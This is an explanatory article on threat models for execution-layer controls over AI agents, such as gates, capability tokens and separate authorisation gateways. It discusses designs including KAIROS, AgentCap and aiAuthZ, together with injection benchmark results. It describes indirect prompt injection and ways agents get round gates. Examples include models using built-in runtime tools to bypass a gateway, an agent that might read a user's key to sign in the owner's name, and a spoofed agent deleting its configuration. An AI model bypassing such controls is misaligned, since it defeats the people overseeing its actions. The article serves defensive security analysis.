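# Threat models for execution-layer controls on AI agents: who must be trusted and who is assumed adversarial

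## What execution-layer controls are and what it means to trust a role

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file, sending a message or moving money, and the surrounding software carries them out. An execution-layer control is a mechanism outside the model that allows, blocks or holds each action before it takes effect. The gate is the component that makes or enforces that decision. Approval prompts, sandboxes with a filtered network connection and signed spending permissions can all be execution-layer controls, as long as the agent cannot bypass them.

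The case for putting a control at the execution layer rests on a weakness of language models. A model receives its user's instructions and the web pages, e-mails and files it reads as one stream of text, and it does not reliably tell instructions from data. An attacker who hides a sentence in an invoice or a code repository may therefore steer the agent that reads it, an attack security researchers call indirect prompt injection. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) notes that defences built into the prompt or the model make such steering less likely but give no structural guarantee against it. A gate can give one because it depends on keys, rules, machines and the people in charge of them, rather than on the model's behaviour.

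### One payment, from proposal to bank

Suppose a small firm uses an agent for bookkeeping. The agent reads an e-mailed invoice from a supplier for 400 euros. The model then produces a structured request to pay 400 euros to a specific account under a specific invoice number. This request is only text, so no money has moved yet. The program that runs the agent passes the request to the gate.

The gate compares the request with a rule that someone at the firm wrote earlier, which lets the agent pay accounts on the list of approved suppliers up to 500 euros per invoice. The account is on the list and the amount is under the limit, so the gate allows the payment and obtains a signature on a permission that names the account, the amount and an expiry time. Engineers call this kind of signed, limited permission a capability token. The bank checks the signature against a key the firm registered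 with it and makes the transfer. The gate writes an entry in its log.

Four roles share power over these 400 euros. The agent can propose anything. The policy author writes or changes the rules that the gate applies. The signing-key holder is whoever can produce signatures that the gate or the target system, here the bank, accepts as authority, whether the key sits inside the gate or in a separate signing service. The runtime operator runs the machines.

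It often helps to divide the operator's role between an agent-host operator, who runs the agent's machine, and a gate operator, who runs the gate's machine. In a small firm, one administrator may do both. If the gate is a software library inside the agent's process, an intruder who takes over that process also controls the gate. If the gate runs on a separate machine, the same intruder can make the agent request anything, but each request must still pass the gate's rule.

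The separation achieves little if the bank also accepts orders that bypass the gate. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for agents that change cloud systems, requires that no agent runtime hold standing credentials that authorise a change to production systems, and that those systems accept changes only from the broker (the gate, in the terms used here) and from sessions the broker issues. For the bookkeeping firm, this means the online-banking password must never be on the agent's machine. The firm's security also depends partly on the bank's own access checks, and the broker design lists the target platforms' access controls among its trusted components.

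### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, a component or person is trusted if its failure can break the guarantee, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. It is trustworthy if there are good grounds for expecting that it will not fail. An intern with a copy of the signing key is trusted, even if nobody has checked the intern's references. A scrupulous accountant who has no key, no say over the rule and no access to the machines is not trusted in this sense. Designers try to keep the number of trusted parties low and to have good reasons for relying on each one that remains.

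The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and people whose failure can break the guarantee. What it includes depends on the guarantee. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, include the model's weights, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the sandboxes, the credential store and the document indexes. Hempel and colleagues leave the model out and treat it as hostile. The two positions are compatible because tampering with the weights would break a guarantee that the agent behaves well, but not a guarantee that it cannot pay out more than 500 euros on an invoice.

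### The reference monitor

The idea of a gate is more than fifty years old. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported the work of a panel for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Commercial systems were inadequate for this. Anderson wrote that their designers had assumed a benign environment, so the existing controls were meant to contain accidents and errors.

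The panel assumed a malicious user instead, meaning someone with legitimate access to the system who can write and run programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, adds that the term avoids futile arguments about motive, since a foreign spy and a disgruntled employee pose the same technical problem. An AI agent with a command line fits this description fairly well because it has legitimate access and writes programs. People can decide how to confine it without first settling whether it has motives or what they are.

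The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a piece of data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user behind the program may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson attached three requirements to any mechanism that implements the idea:

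- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements too.
- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that somebody can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works correctly in every case.

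Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files through the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole could not meet the requirements for a monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it. Systems today still face this problem, because everything that escapes the check joins the trusted base, and a larger base is harder to verify.

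In the invoice example, the gate is "always invoked" because the agent doesn't have the bank password. "Tamper-proof" means that neither the agent nor an intruder on its machine can change the gate's program or its rule. "Small enough" means that a competent reviewer can read the whole gate and test it. Anderson acknowledges that the concept also presupposes reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. The list of permissions comes from what Anderson calls "an external authority", so even a perfect monitor will enforce a bad rule.

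### What current designs put in the trusted base

Hempel and colleagues cite the 1972 scheme, and their system, KAIROS, follows it closely. An unmodified coding agent runs in a small virtual machine. A monitor on the host machine intercepts every file operation on the working directory and every outbound network request, then releases, refuses or holds it. Held actions go to a "decision oracle", by default a second language model, which judges them against the user's task. The stated trusted computing base consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host.

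That list is short partly because the paper states other requirements as separate assumptions. It assumes that the monitor covers every channel from the agent to the outside. It also assumes that the company providing the model does not collude with the attacker, because traffic to that company passes through without a decision. The operator, who deploys the monitor and writes its policy, is assumed to be out of the attacker's reach. By the definition above, the provider and the operator are therefore trusted too, although the provider need not be if the model runs inside the virtual machine. The paper also assumes that the monitor is small and resists tampering, and the prototype relies on a hypervisor, a layered file system and a web proxy from other projects.

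KAIROS clearly separates two properties that have different trusted bases. Confinement means that no action takes effect outside until the monitor releases it, and it holds whatever the agent does. Authorisation means that the monitor releases only the right actions. KAIROS does not guarantee authorisation, because it depends on the policy, on the oracle and on the agent not disguising the values it copies from untrusted sources. KAIROS trusts the oracle "to be benign, but not to be correct", and limits the damage it can do by letting it decide only the cases that the policy leaves open and never letting it overturn a refusal.

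Authorisation therefore needs to be measured. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 injection cases, an agent running on GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 47.0 percent of cases without a defence. With KAIROS, it did so in 2.7 percent of cases and completed 85.1 percent of its ordinary tasks. With the oracle removed and every doubtful action refused, attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of its tasks. In this test, at least, the security came from the rules that the trusted operator had written, while the oracle allowed the agent to complete more tasks. Because the benchmark simulates its tools in memory, the test used an adapter in place of the virtual machine's boundary. The results are therefore evidence about authorisation but provide little evidence about confinement.

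*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that issues permissions to agent processes. Its trusted base includes the runtime's own managers, the logic that assembles them on the host, the issuers of permissions, the human who approves requests, the providers that touch files and networks, the add-on modules that the host accepts, the providers' registered policies, the Python interpreter, the storage system and the host's operating system. The database administrator must also be trusted, because anyone with direct access to the database can alter the records. When the graphical interface is switched on, it and all its third-party packages must be trusted too.

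"The host" in KAIROS also contains an operating system that somebody administers, so Agent libOS's longer list does not by itself make it the weaker design. The two are still not equally strong, because Agent libOS runs inside an ordinary Python process and, as Zhang states, is not a kernel-level sandbox, so an approved native program can act outside its checks. The longer list lets a reader see such limits. A firm that installed this gate for its invoices would learn from the list that it depends on its database administrator, which it could not have learned from the word "host".

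Zhang offers some evidence of how much each entry in such a list matters by removing parts of the runtime one at a time and running the same 33 scripted tasks. With the complete runtime, none of the 119 effects was unauthorised. Without the rule that a child process may not receive more authority than its parent, one of 120 was, and without the separation between processes' memory areas, two of 121 were. Removing the approval check at the point where an action touches a resource let no unauthorised effects through. The numbers are small and come from scripted plans, and a part that made no difference here might matter a great deal against an attacker looking for the gap.

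### Compromised and mistaken holders

A role-holder can fail in two ways. It can be compromised, meaning an attacker exercises the role's powers, or mistaken, meaning the rightful holder uses them wrongly with no attacker in control. The table applies this distinction to the invoice.

| Role | Power over the payment | Compromised | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Proposes it | Asks to pay the attacker's account | Reads 400 euros as 4,000 |
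| Policy author | Sets the limit and the supplier list | Attacker adds an account to the list | Types a limit of 5,000 for 500 |
| Signing-key holder | Signs the permission | Attacker signs payments that the gate never saw | Signs without checking the contents |
| Agent-host operator | Runs the agent's machine | Attacker sends requests in the agent's name | Leaves the bank password on the machine |
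| Gate operator | Runs the gate's machine | Attacker replaces the gate's program | Starts the gate with no rules loaded |

The distinction hardly matters for the agent, because the gate applies the same rule to a request whatever lies behind it. Hempel and colleagues point out that confinement holds equally against an injection, a backdoored model, a poisoned tool and a plain mistake. The distinction matters much more for the trusted roles, because the remedies differ. Locking the signing key in special hardware stops a thief from copying it, but doesn't stop its rightful holder from signing the wrong payment. Revocation, which announces that a key or token is no longer accepted, addresses theft once somebody has noticed it, but doesn't correct a limit mistakenly set at 5,000 euros.

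Anderson complained that designers had prepared for accidents and forgotten malice. Threat models for agents can make the opposite mistake, describing the attacker in detail while assuming that the policy author never makes errors. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, which covers the company's own agent-control software, is a useful exception. The remaining risks it lists include policies that are valid in form but too permissive, and human approvers who make unsafe decisions under time pressure. It also warns that the software allows every action by default when no policy has been loaded. These failures can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could exploit any of them.

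### Whom the guarantee protects

A threat model has to specify whose interests it defends, because the same person can be a defender in one model and an adversary in another. For example, a firm that runs its own gate over its own bank account may reasonably treat itself as trusted, because if its administrator switches the gate off and the money disappears, the firm has hurt itself. Hempel and colleagues do this when they assume that the operator who writes the policy is also the person who gives the agent its task.

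Now suppose the 400 euros belong to a client whose bills the firm pays. The client is a relying party, someone who depends on the control without running it. The gate, key and rule are the same, but the firm's administrator is now one of the people the control should restrain. The firm's log was good evidence for the firm, but for the client it is a statement by an interested party.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) takes the relying party's perspective. Its adversary may control the operator's machines, the network path and the operator's audit systems, so the design gets its evidence from the services that the agent calls. Each service uses its own key to sign a receipt for what it received. In the invoice case, the bank would sign, and the firm could not forge the bank's signature. The paper acknowledges that the relying party must still trust the services, because the design cannot detect what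 they fabricate if all of them collude with the operator. Receipts also cannot prevent an action, because they are issued after it.

### Prevention, detection and proof

To judge how useful a control remains when a given role-holder fails, we can ask what it still prevents, what somebody can detect afterwards, and what anyone can prove to an outsider who trusts neither side. The answers often differ. *Airlock* (2026), a design that puts the gate in a protected virtual machine, states that a break-in to that machine ends enforcement and makes later log entries worthless, but leaves earlier entries intact.

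Four tools account for much of the difference between detection and proof. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows that this exact message was signed with the key, but not that the message is true or that the holder understood it. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, the attacker can submit any text to the signing service, so a signature alone does not show that the text's claims are true.

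A shared-key authentication code, or HMAC, serves a similar purpose using one secret key that both parties hold. Either party could have computed the code, so it can convince the two of them, but not a third party, of who produced it.

Each entry in a hash-chained log contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry invalidates all the later fingerprints. But whoever controls the entire log can recompute the chain, and the change can then be detected only if someone else has kept a recent fingerprint.

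A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the operating system cannot read or alter. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, about which code it loaded there. The computer's owner can still switch it off, and anyone relying on the TEE must also trust the chip's maker.

Suppose the firm's gate operator runs an altered gate for one hour, lets 4,000 euros go to a stranger, and then restores the original. The bank receives a valid signature, so the payment goes through unless the bank has its own limit. The firm's bookkeeper may notice the payment on the bank statement. The hash-chained log will not help, because the altered gate could write a false entry and the chain would still verify. The bank can prove to an auditor that the firm's key signed the order, which protects the bank, but the signature does not show whether the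 gate applied the 500-euro rule. If the firm and the bank had used a shared-key code instead, the bank could not prove that the order came from the firm, because the bank could have computed the code itself.

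## A design that distrusts only the agent (AgentCap)

Many recent designs assume that hostile text may steer the model, but they trust the gate, its keys, its operators and the author of its rules, and so leave tampering with the gate out of their threat models. This is probably the most common assignment of trust in the field. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a design for asking a person to approve an agent's risky actions, treats the agent as fully adversarial and trusts the gateway's host, policy and credentials. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) divides trust in the same way and also assumes that the policy faithfully represents what the user wants. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a design that checks permissions at the moment an action takes effect, counts the services that issue permissions among its trusted components, so its guarantee does not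 cover an issuer that signs dishonestly.

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, state their trust assumptions in enough detail to test them. Their adversary may control web pages, tool results and messages from other agents, and can therefore choose which tools the model calls and with what arguments. They trust AgentCap's own components, its cryptographic keys and the network transport, and they assume the adversary cannot bypass the tool interface. They also trust the policy author to state correctly which actions a task may perform and which sources of information may justify them.

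### From a proposed call to a signed permission

AgentCap works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A wrapper presents the tools to the agent and intercepts every call. A policy engine decides whether to allow each call and signs a capability token for those it allows. A gateway in front of the tools verifies the token before forwarding the call. The policy engine and the gateway form the gate.

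When the bookkeeping agent proposes to pay 400 euros, it must also declare an intent from a fixed list, for example "pay bill". The policy engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

1. AgentCap has not already sandboxed the agent, which means stripping it of all authority after suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested capability is in the catalogue of known tools.
3. Protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, come from an acceptable source.
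4. The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score reaches the capability's threshold.
6. The agent holds valid tokens, in the same session, for everything the policy lists as a prerequisite.
7. The new token would not give the agent a combination of permissions that the policy forbids.

In Suresh and Gao's example banking policy, a payment requires a trust score of at least 0.8 and a valid token for reading the account balance. The resulting token allows one call and expires after 30 seconds. The policy language has no field that caps an argument's value, so the firm's 500-euro limit would have to be enforced elsewhere, perhaps by the bank.

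The condition on intent gives limited protection because the model supplies the declaration, so a hijacked model can declare "pay bill" while stealing. Suresh and Gao do not claim that the condition prevents this. The declaration ties a token to one approved purpose, which stops the agent from reusing the token for another.

The token has thirteen fields. Five describe what the agent may do: the action, the resource, the declared intent, the number of calls and the expiry time. The others are the token's identifier, the agent, the session, the trust score at the time of issue, the issue time, the prerequisites, the forbidden combinations and a reference to the log entry for the decision. The policy engine signs all the fields with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, so the gateway can authenticate the token without contacting the engine. The signature can protect only facts that stay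 fixed, so the gateway also checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, that it has calls left, that the agent presenting it is the one it names, and that the call matches its action and resource.

The thirteen fields include neither the recipient nor the amount. The engine examines the recipient before it signs, but the token names only a resource, such as the account's transfers. The firm therefore relies on the wrapper to send the tool the same recipient that the engine approved. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) instead uses a gateway that computes an authentication code over the complete request, including the recipient. The component that executes the action recomputes the code, so a changed recipient invalidates the approval. AgentCap's threat model permits relying on the wrapper because it assumes the wrapper is trusted, but a cryptographic check could have made that reliance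 unnecessary.

### Tracing where an argument came from

An action's content often does not reveal whether it is an attack, because the difference lies in who asked for it. For *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), one author reviewed all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a similar benchmark, and found for each a routine situation in which a user might ask for the same thing. For example, an attacker might change the recipient of a recurring payment to steal the money, while a tenant might request the same change because the building has a new management company.

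AgentCap uses argument provenance, a record of where each value came from. The policy author marks some sources as trusted, normally the user's instruction and selected fields that the application maintains, and marks free text from e-mails, documents and web pages as untrusted. The policy author also lists the arguments to protect. The engine refuses a call if a protected argument's value appears only in untrusted sources. A value that also appears in a trusted source passes.

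Applied to the invoice, this rule can block a genuine payment. The supplier's account number arrived in an e-mail, so if it appears nowhere else, AgentCap blocks the payment even though the bill is real. If the firm also keeps the number in its own ledger, and the policy author has marked that ledger field as trusted, AgentCap allows the payment and blocks a forged invoice with a different account number. This depends on the attacker being unable to change the ledger. If suppliers can edit their own records through a web form, the field should not be marked as trusted, because the engine will approve a fraudulent payment even though it applies the rule correctly.

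### Delegation that can only narrow

When an agent passes part of its work to another agent, the second agent needs some authority of its own. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the general method. Each agent in the chain issues a new signed token to the next, and the service at the end verifies that every link only tightened the limits. Some token formats let the holder add limits without contacting the issuer. *CAPMAS* (2026), for instance, builds on one such format, Macaroons.

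AgentCap states the rule as five relations. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed, with a prime marking the new token:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Suppose a supervising agent holds a token for three look-ups of the account balance, valid for 30 seconds, with two further delegations allowed. It can give a worker two look-ups for 20 seconds with one further delegation, but not the right to make a payment, look up a different account or use the token for an extra minute. The number of delegations left falls at every step, so no chain of delegations can continue indefinitely.

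The delegating agent signs each link. The gateway works back from the last token to the first, checking the signature, the five relations and any revocation at every link. It then checks the original token against the policy engine's key. Revoking an earlier token makes the whole chain fail. In two controlled scenarios, Suresh and Gao made nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, and AgentCap rejected all nine.

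The relations limit each new token separately, but not their total. A supervisor with a token for one payment could give two workers a token for one payment each without violating any of the relations. To prevent a double payment, the gateway must also count the workers' calls against the supervisor's allowance.

### The trust score

AgentCap gives each agent a trust score t between 0 and 1. After a normal outcome, the score rises slightly towards 1, to t + r(1 − t), where r is a recovery rate. After an anomaly, it falls to t(1 − d), where d is a decay rate. An anomaly is either a refusal by the gate or a completed call that the surrounding software labels suspicious.

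By default, the score starts at 0.8, with a recovery rate of 0.01 and a decay rate of 0.3. Each anomaly therefore multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row lower it to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second anomaly, and AgentCap sandboxes it after the third, when the score falls below 0.3.

The printed payment rule is much stricter. It requires a score of 0.8, which is an agent's starting score, so a single refusal prevents the agent from obtaining a new payment token. At a recovery rate of 0.01, it then needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to climb from 0.560 back to 0.8. An attacker who cannot steal from the firm might still stop its payments by planting an instruction that the gate is certain to refuse. Suresh and Gao tested 23 combinations of settings and report that AgentCap sandboxed the misbehaving agent after one to ten anomalies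 and authorised the legitimate request in every trial. One combination started agents at 0.6, so the legitimate request presumably needed less trust than a payment does. The trials therefore do not rule out this kind of disruption.

### The two benchmarks

Suresh and Gao measured AgentCap on two public collections of attacks. One of them, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark hides the attacker's instruction in data that the agent will read during the user's task, and it pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. At launch it had 629 cases, which Hempel and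 colleagues also used, and 144 of these came from pairing the bank's 16 user tasks with its 9 injection tasks. The later version that Suresh and Gao used has 97 user tasks and 949 attacked cases.

After each run, a program checks the state of the simulated environment to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

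*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions would cause direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door, and the other 32 would have the agent steal private data and send it away. The test is simpler than AgentDojo. Each case starts as if the agent had already called the right tool and received a prepared result containing the attacker's instruction (in a review of a dentist, for example). The test then records what the agent does next. InjecAgent does not measure whether the agent is still useful, so Suresh and Gao built 51 attack-free cases from the 17 requests.

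### Results

Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each AgentDojo environment from the descriptions of its tools and user tasks, and froze the policies before the evaluation. They then ran GPT-4o (2024) and the newer GPT-5.4, each with and without AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
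| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% / 5.09% | 73.61% / 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% / 0.00% | 75.68% / 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% / 8.63% | 74.10% / 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% / 0.00% | 72.96% / 65.37% |

The gate also blocked some legitimate work. With no attack present, task completion on AgentDojo fell by 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 7.2 points for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, it fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points, respectively.

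Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, so they give no measure of random variation. As a rough guide, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports margins of about 2.6 points on tasks completed under attack and about 3 points on attack success for GPT-4o without a defence on AgentDojo. By that standard, the fall in attack success from 45.63 to 5.09 percent is far too large to be chance, but the small rise in completed tasks, from 73.61 to 74.88 percent, could be chance.

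The GPT-4o figures are probably a better measure of these policies than the zeros for GPT-5.4, because a gate is supposed to work whatever the model does. Suresh and Gao trace the attacks that still succeeded on GPT-4o to three causes. Some aimed only at the text of the agent's answer, which a gate on tools does not control. Others used an argument that the policy left unprotected, or brought in a value through a field that the policy had not labelled. The last two causes are gaps in the policy, which a newer model does not fix. If GPT-5.4 ran under the same frozen policies, as the description implies, part of its zero comes from the model declining to follow instructions that would have exploited those gaps.

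The comparison with Progent also depends on who wrote the policy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules for each task and revise them as the agent works. A separate program proves whether a revision only removes permissions. If so, the revision takes effect at once, but if it adds any, it needs approval. On the paper's version of AgentDojo, attack success fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent even with every request for more permissions approved automatically, and to zero when a person reviewed the policies. Ma and Schmid, who adapted the released code, counted 24 successes in 629 attacks, or 3.8 percent.

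Suresh and Gao ran Progent on their 949 cases and report that AgentCap let fewer attacks through and left the agent more useful. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 68.04 percent of its attack-free tasks under Progent and 78.35 percent under AgentCap. Under attack, it completed 59.64 and 74.88 percent, respectively. They explain that Progent's generated rules often restrict an argument to values that the model foresaw, and so block legitimate calls. That explanation is plausible, but people who had already read the benchmark's user tasks wrote AgentCap's policies, and a firm that installs a gate cannot read its future tasks. The result is therefore partly a comparison between a well-informed human author and an automatic one, which makes it weaker evidence about the two enforcement mechanisms.

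The attacks are also fairly weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues put a second language model between the tools and the agent and told it to remove anything suspicious from the tools' output, and attack success on AgentDojo dropped to zero. When they wrote more deceptive injections for the Slack environment and let an attacking model refine them against the defence, 30 percent succeeded. They recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent for security evaluations. AgentCap should be less sensitive to clever wording, because the engine checks where a value came from and doesn't judge how persuasive the text is. An attacker who adapts to AgentCap would look for arguments that the policy leaves unprotected, and neither benchmark tests this.

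### If the policy engine fails

The policy engine both decides whether to allow an action and signs the token, so an intruder who controls it can skip all seven conditions and sign a token for any agent, action and resource. The gateway will accept the token because its signature is valid, it has not expired, its allowance is unused and it matches the call. The gateway cannot detect that the recipient came from a forged invoice, because it leaves that check to the engine. Only limits outside AgentCap, such as a cap at the bank, can still block the action.

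A compromised engine also weakens detection. AgentCap creates each log entry in the same branch of code that makes the decision, and the signed token refers to that entry. This is a sensible precaution against a programmer forgetting to log something or logging it inaccurately. But an intruder in the engine can write a plausible entry for a fraudulent payment and sign a token that refers to it. The firm and its auditor then have a valid signature and a false log, as they did with the altered gate.

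Narrowing delegation doesn't help, because every link in the chain is checked against a token that the intruder wrote. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for chains of security checks, makes the general point that narrowing "cannot repair a maliciously authorized root".

Separating the component that decides from the one that executes does not remove the problem either, because an attacker needs to take over only one of them. Ma and Schmid use this separation in SecureClaw and list what breaks when each trusted component is compromised. A compromised policy engine can authorise forbidden requests, while a compromised executor means a complete loss of control over actions, because only the executor can reach the outside services. *AID-Guard* (2026) reduces the damage from a stolen signing key by requiring each token to match a record on the server, but an attacker who takes over the gateway or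 the record store still defeats the design.

A more ordinary danger is that the policy author makes a mistake, and AgentCap includes an analyser to catch such mistakes before deployment. It checks which permissions an agent could hold at the same time and whether each legitimate workflow can finish. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it found that no agent could ever obtain permission to delete a customer, because two rules contradicted each other. The banking policy had a similar flaw. Both policies were Suresh and Gao's own, and both errors blocked too much rather than too little. The analyser cannot determine whether a source marked as trusted deserves that trust, and Suresh and Gao say their tools cannot make up for a wrongly trusted source or an over-permissive rule.

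### Why a perfect score would not reveal this

In both benchmarks, an attack is a piece of text placed where the agent will read it. No test case involves replacing the gateway's program, adding a rule to the policy or signing a token. The newer *AgentDyn* (2026) has more open-ended tasks but still consists of user tasks, injection tasks, tools and environments. If AgentCap's policy engine contained a back door that signed whatever one particular outsider requested, AgentCap would get the same scores, including both zeros, because no test case uses the back door. The controlled scenarios in the AgentCap paper have the same limit, since the misbehaving party in them is always an agent.

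A short formula shows what the scores do measure. Let F be the event that a trusted role fails. The probability of an unauthorised payment is then at most

P(F) + P(unauthorised payment, given that no trusted role fails)

The benchmarks help to estimate the second term for the kinds of attack they contain. The first depends on how the firm stores its keys, who can log in to the policy engine's machine and how carefully changes to the rules are reviewed, so it will differ between firms that install identical software. The benchmarks do provide some evidence about the policy author, because the attacks that got through on GPT-4o exposed mistakes in the policies. But the researchers wrote those policies, and a customer will write its own.

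### The case for trusting everything else

This threat model is a good place to start because almost anyone can attempt an indirect prompt injection. Zhan and colleagues gave the low technical skill it requires as a reason for building InjecAgent. Sending a firm a doctored invoice is easy, whereas breaking into its policy engine takes skill and some form of access. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that outsiders can plant text in an agent's data but usually cannot touch the agent's internals. These arguments are about how easy the attacks are, not how often each occurs. Still, a gate that stops injected instructions is worth having even if it does nothing against a break-in to the policy engine.

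Suresh and Gao also argue that treating the policy and its labels as explicit, security-critical configuration lets people review the trust boundary. An auditor can read a rule that marks a ledger field as trusted and ask who can edit that field, whereas no one can review a model's disposition to ignore hostile e-mails in the same way.

The argument is weaker for organisations that attract capable attackers or whose own staff might be tempted to steal. Without AgentCap, a thief has to hijack the particular agent that holds the bank credentials. AgentCap's policy engine can sign permissions for every agent the firm runs, so breaking into it gives a thief more than hijacking one agent would. As injections become less profitable, such attackers have more reason to target the engine.

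Suresh and Gao also assume that the adversary cannot bypass the wrapper, which is reasonable when the adversary can only plant text. But an agent that can run programs on the machine that hosts the wrapper and its connections might call the tools directly.

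## A gate moved off the agent's machine (aiAuthZ)

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) goes further than AgentCap by treating the agent's whole machine as untrusted, including the model, the documents it reads and the runtime (the program that runs the agent and carries out its calls). An intruder in a process also controls any permission check inside it, so *aiAuthZ* puts the gate, which it calls a gateway, on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials.

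Agents often have enough access to make this a practical concern. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing and attacking a group of agents that had e-mail accounts, a chat server and unrestricted command lines. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, so they could also have edited any permission rule stored there.

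A check inside the runtime can also fail without an intruder. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks, five of which can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch awaiting approval, while a parallel action went ahead. With live models driving the frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, which did not trigger the fault.

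### Tying each message to a person

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent takes requests in an office chat. The owner may order payments, but an intern may only look up balances. The intern writes, "This is the owner, pay 4,000 euros to this account." The model can judge who sent the message only from its text. *Approve What, Exactly?* summarises a case from Shapira and colleagues in which an outsider changed a Discord display name to the owner's and opened a private channel. The agent accepted the name, deleted its memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access.

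In aiAuthZ, each user's software signs every message with a secret key that the user shares with the gateway. The signature is an HMAC over five fields:

- the user's identifier
- the session's identifier
- a fingerprint of the message text
- a nonce, which is a random value for one use only
- the time

The gateway checks that the time falls within a window, 300 seconds by default, and that the code matches the one it computes with its own copy of the key. It also checks that the nonce is new, so an eavesdropper cannot resend a captured message even within that window. If a firm runs several copies of the gateway, the copies need a shared store of used nonces, or one could accept a message that another has already accepted.

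The first verified message ties the session to its sender, and the gateway then rejects messages from anyone else in that session. Each verified message becomes the session's active message for a limited time, and the runtime must include that message's identifier with every tool call. The intern's message carries the intern's signature, so the gateway applies the intern's permissions whatever the intern wrote in it.

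The signature covers the message but not the tool call. Suppose the owner asks the agent to summarise the day's invoices, and a forged invoice causes the agent to propose a payment. The call quotes a genuine message from the owner, so the gateway checks it against the owner's permissions. Kodathala acknowledges this limit. Binding messages to users helps when the attacker and the active user are different people, but when an injection acts under the user's own authority, only that user's policy limits the damage.

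The scheme also requires users to keep their keys where the agent cannot read them. If the owner signs messages on the same laptop that runs the agent, an agent with command-line access might find the key and sign in the owner's name. *Approve What, Exactly?* makes the same point about passkeys, which are signing keys held on a user's device, when the agent runs on that device.

### Rules and secrets behind the boundary

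For each tool call, the gateway first checks whether the user's role may use the tool. The shipped policy blocks any tool it does not list. The gateway then checks the arguments, such as file paths, web addresses, recipients and the amount of data to write, and finally applies a rate limit. Refused calls do not count towards the limit, so an attacker cannot use up the firm's allowance by planting instructions that the gateway will refuse. In AgentCap, by contrast, refused calls lower the agent's trust score and can stop its payments.

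The agent cannot read the policy, but the gateway returns a reason, such as the forbidden path, with each refusal. A hijacked agent could therefore work out some of the rules by trial and error.

By default, the gateway returns only a verdict and the runtime carries out the call, so a compromised runtime could ignore a refusal. In an optional mode, the gateway itself forwards permitted calls to the service. It can also hold the firm's passwords and access keys in what Kodathala calls a credential broker. The agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway inserts the real value only after allowing the call. Moving the decision to another machine therefore protects the bank account from a compromised runtime only if the runtime has no credentials for the bank.

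### The bypass through built-in tools

Agent runtimes usually come with their own tools for running commands, editing files and fetching web pages. Kodathala tested two runtimes with these tools switched on and the gateway connected. The model carried out the sensitive action with the runtime's own tools, bypassing the gateway. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but one such run is enough to show that installing the gateway does not by itself guarantee that sensitive actions go through it. The gateway also fails to detect these actions, because it can log only the calls it receives.

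An administrator can cause this failure by leaving a default setting unchanged, even if there is no intruder on the host. In the threat model, the agent's machine is untrusted, but the guarantee depends on the person who configures that machine, so the agent-host operator still counts as trusted under the definition used here.

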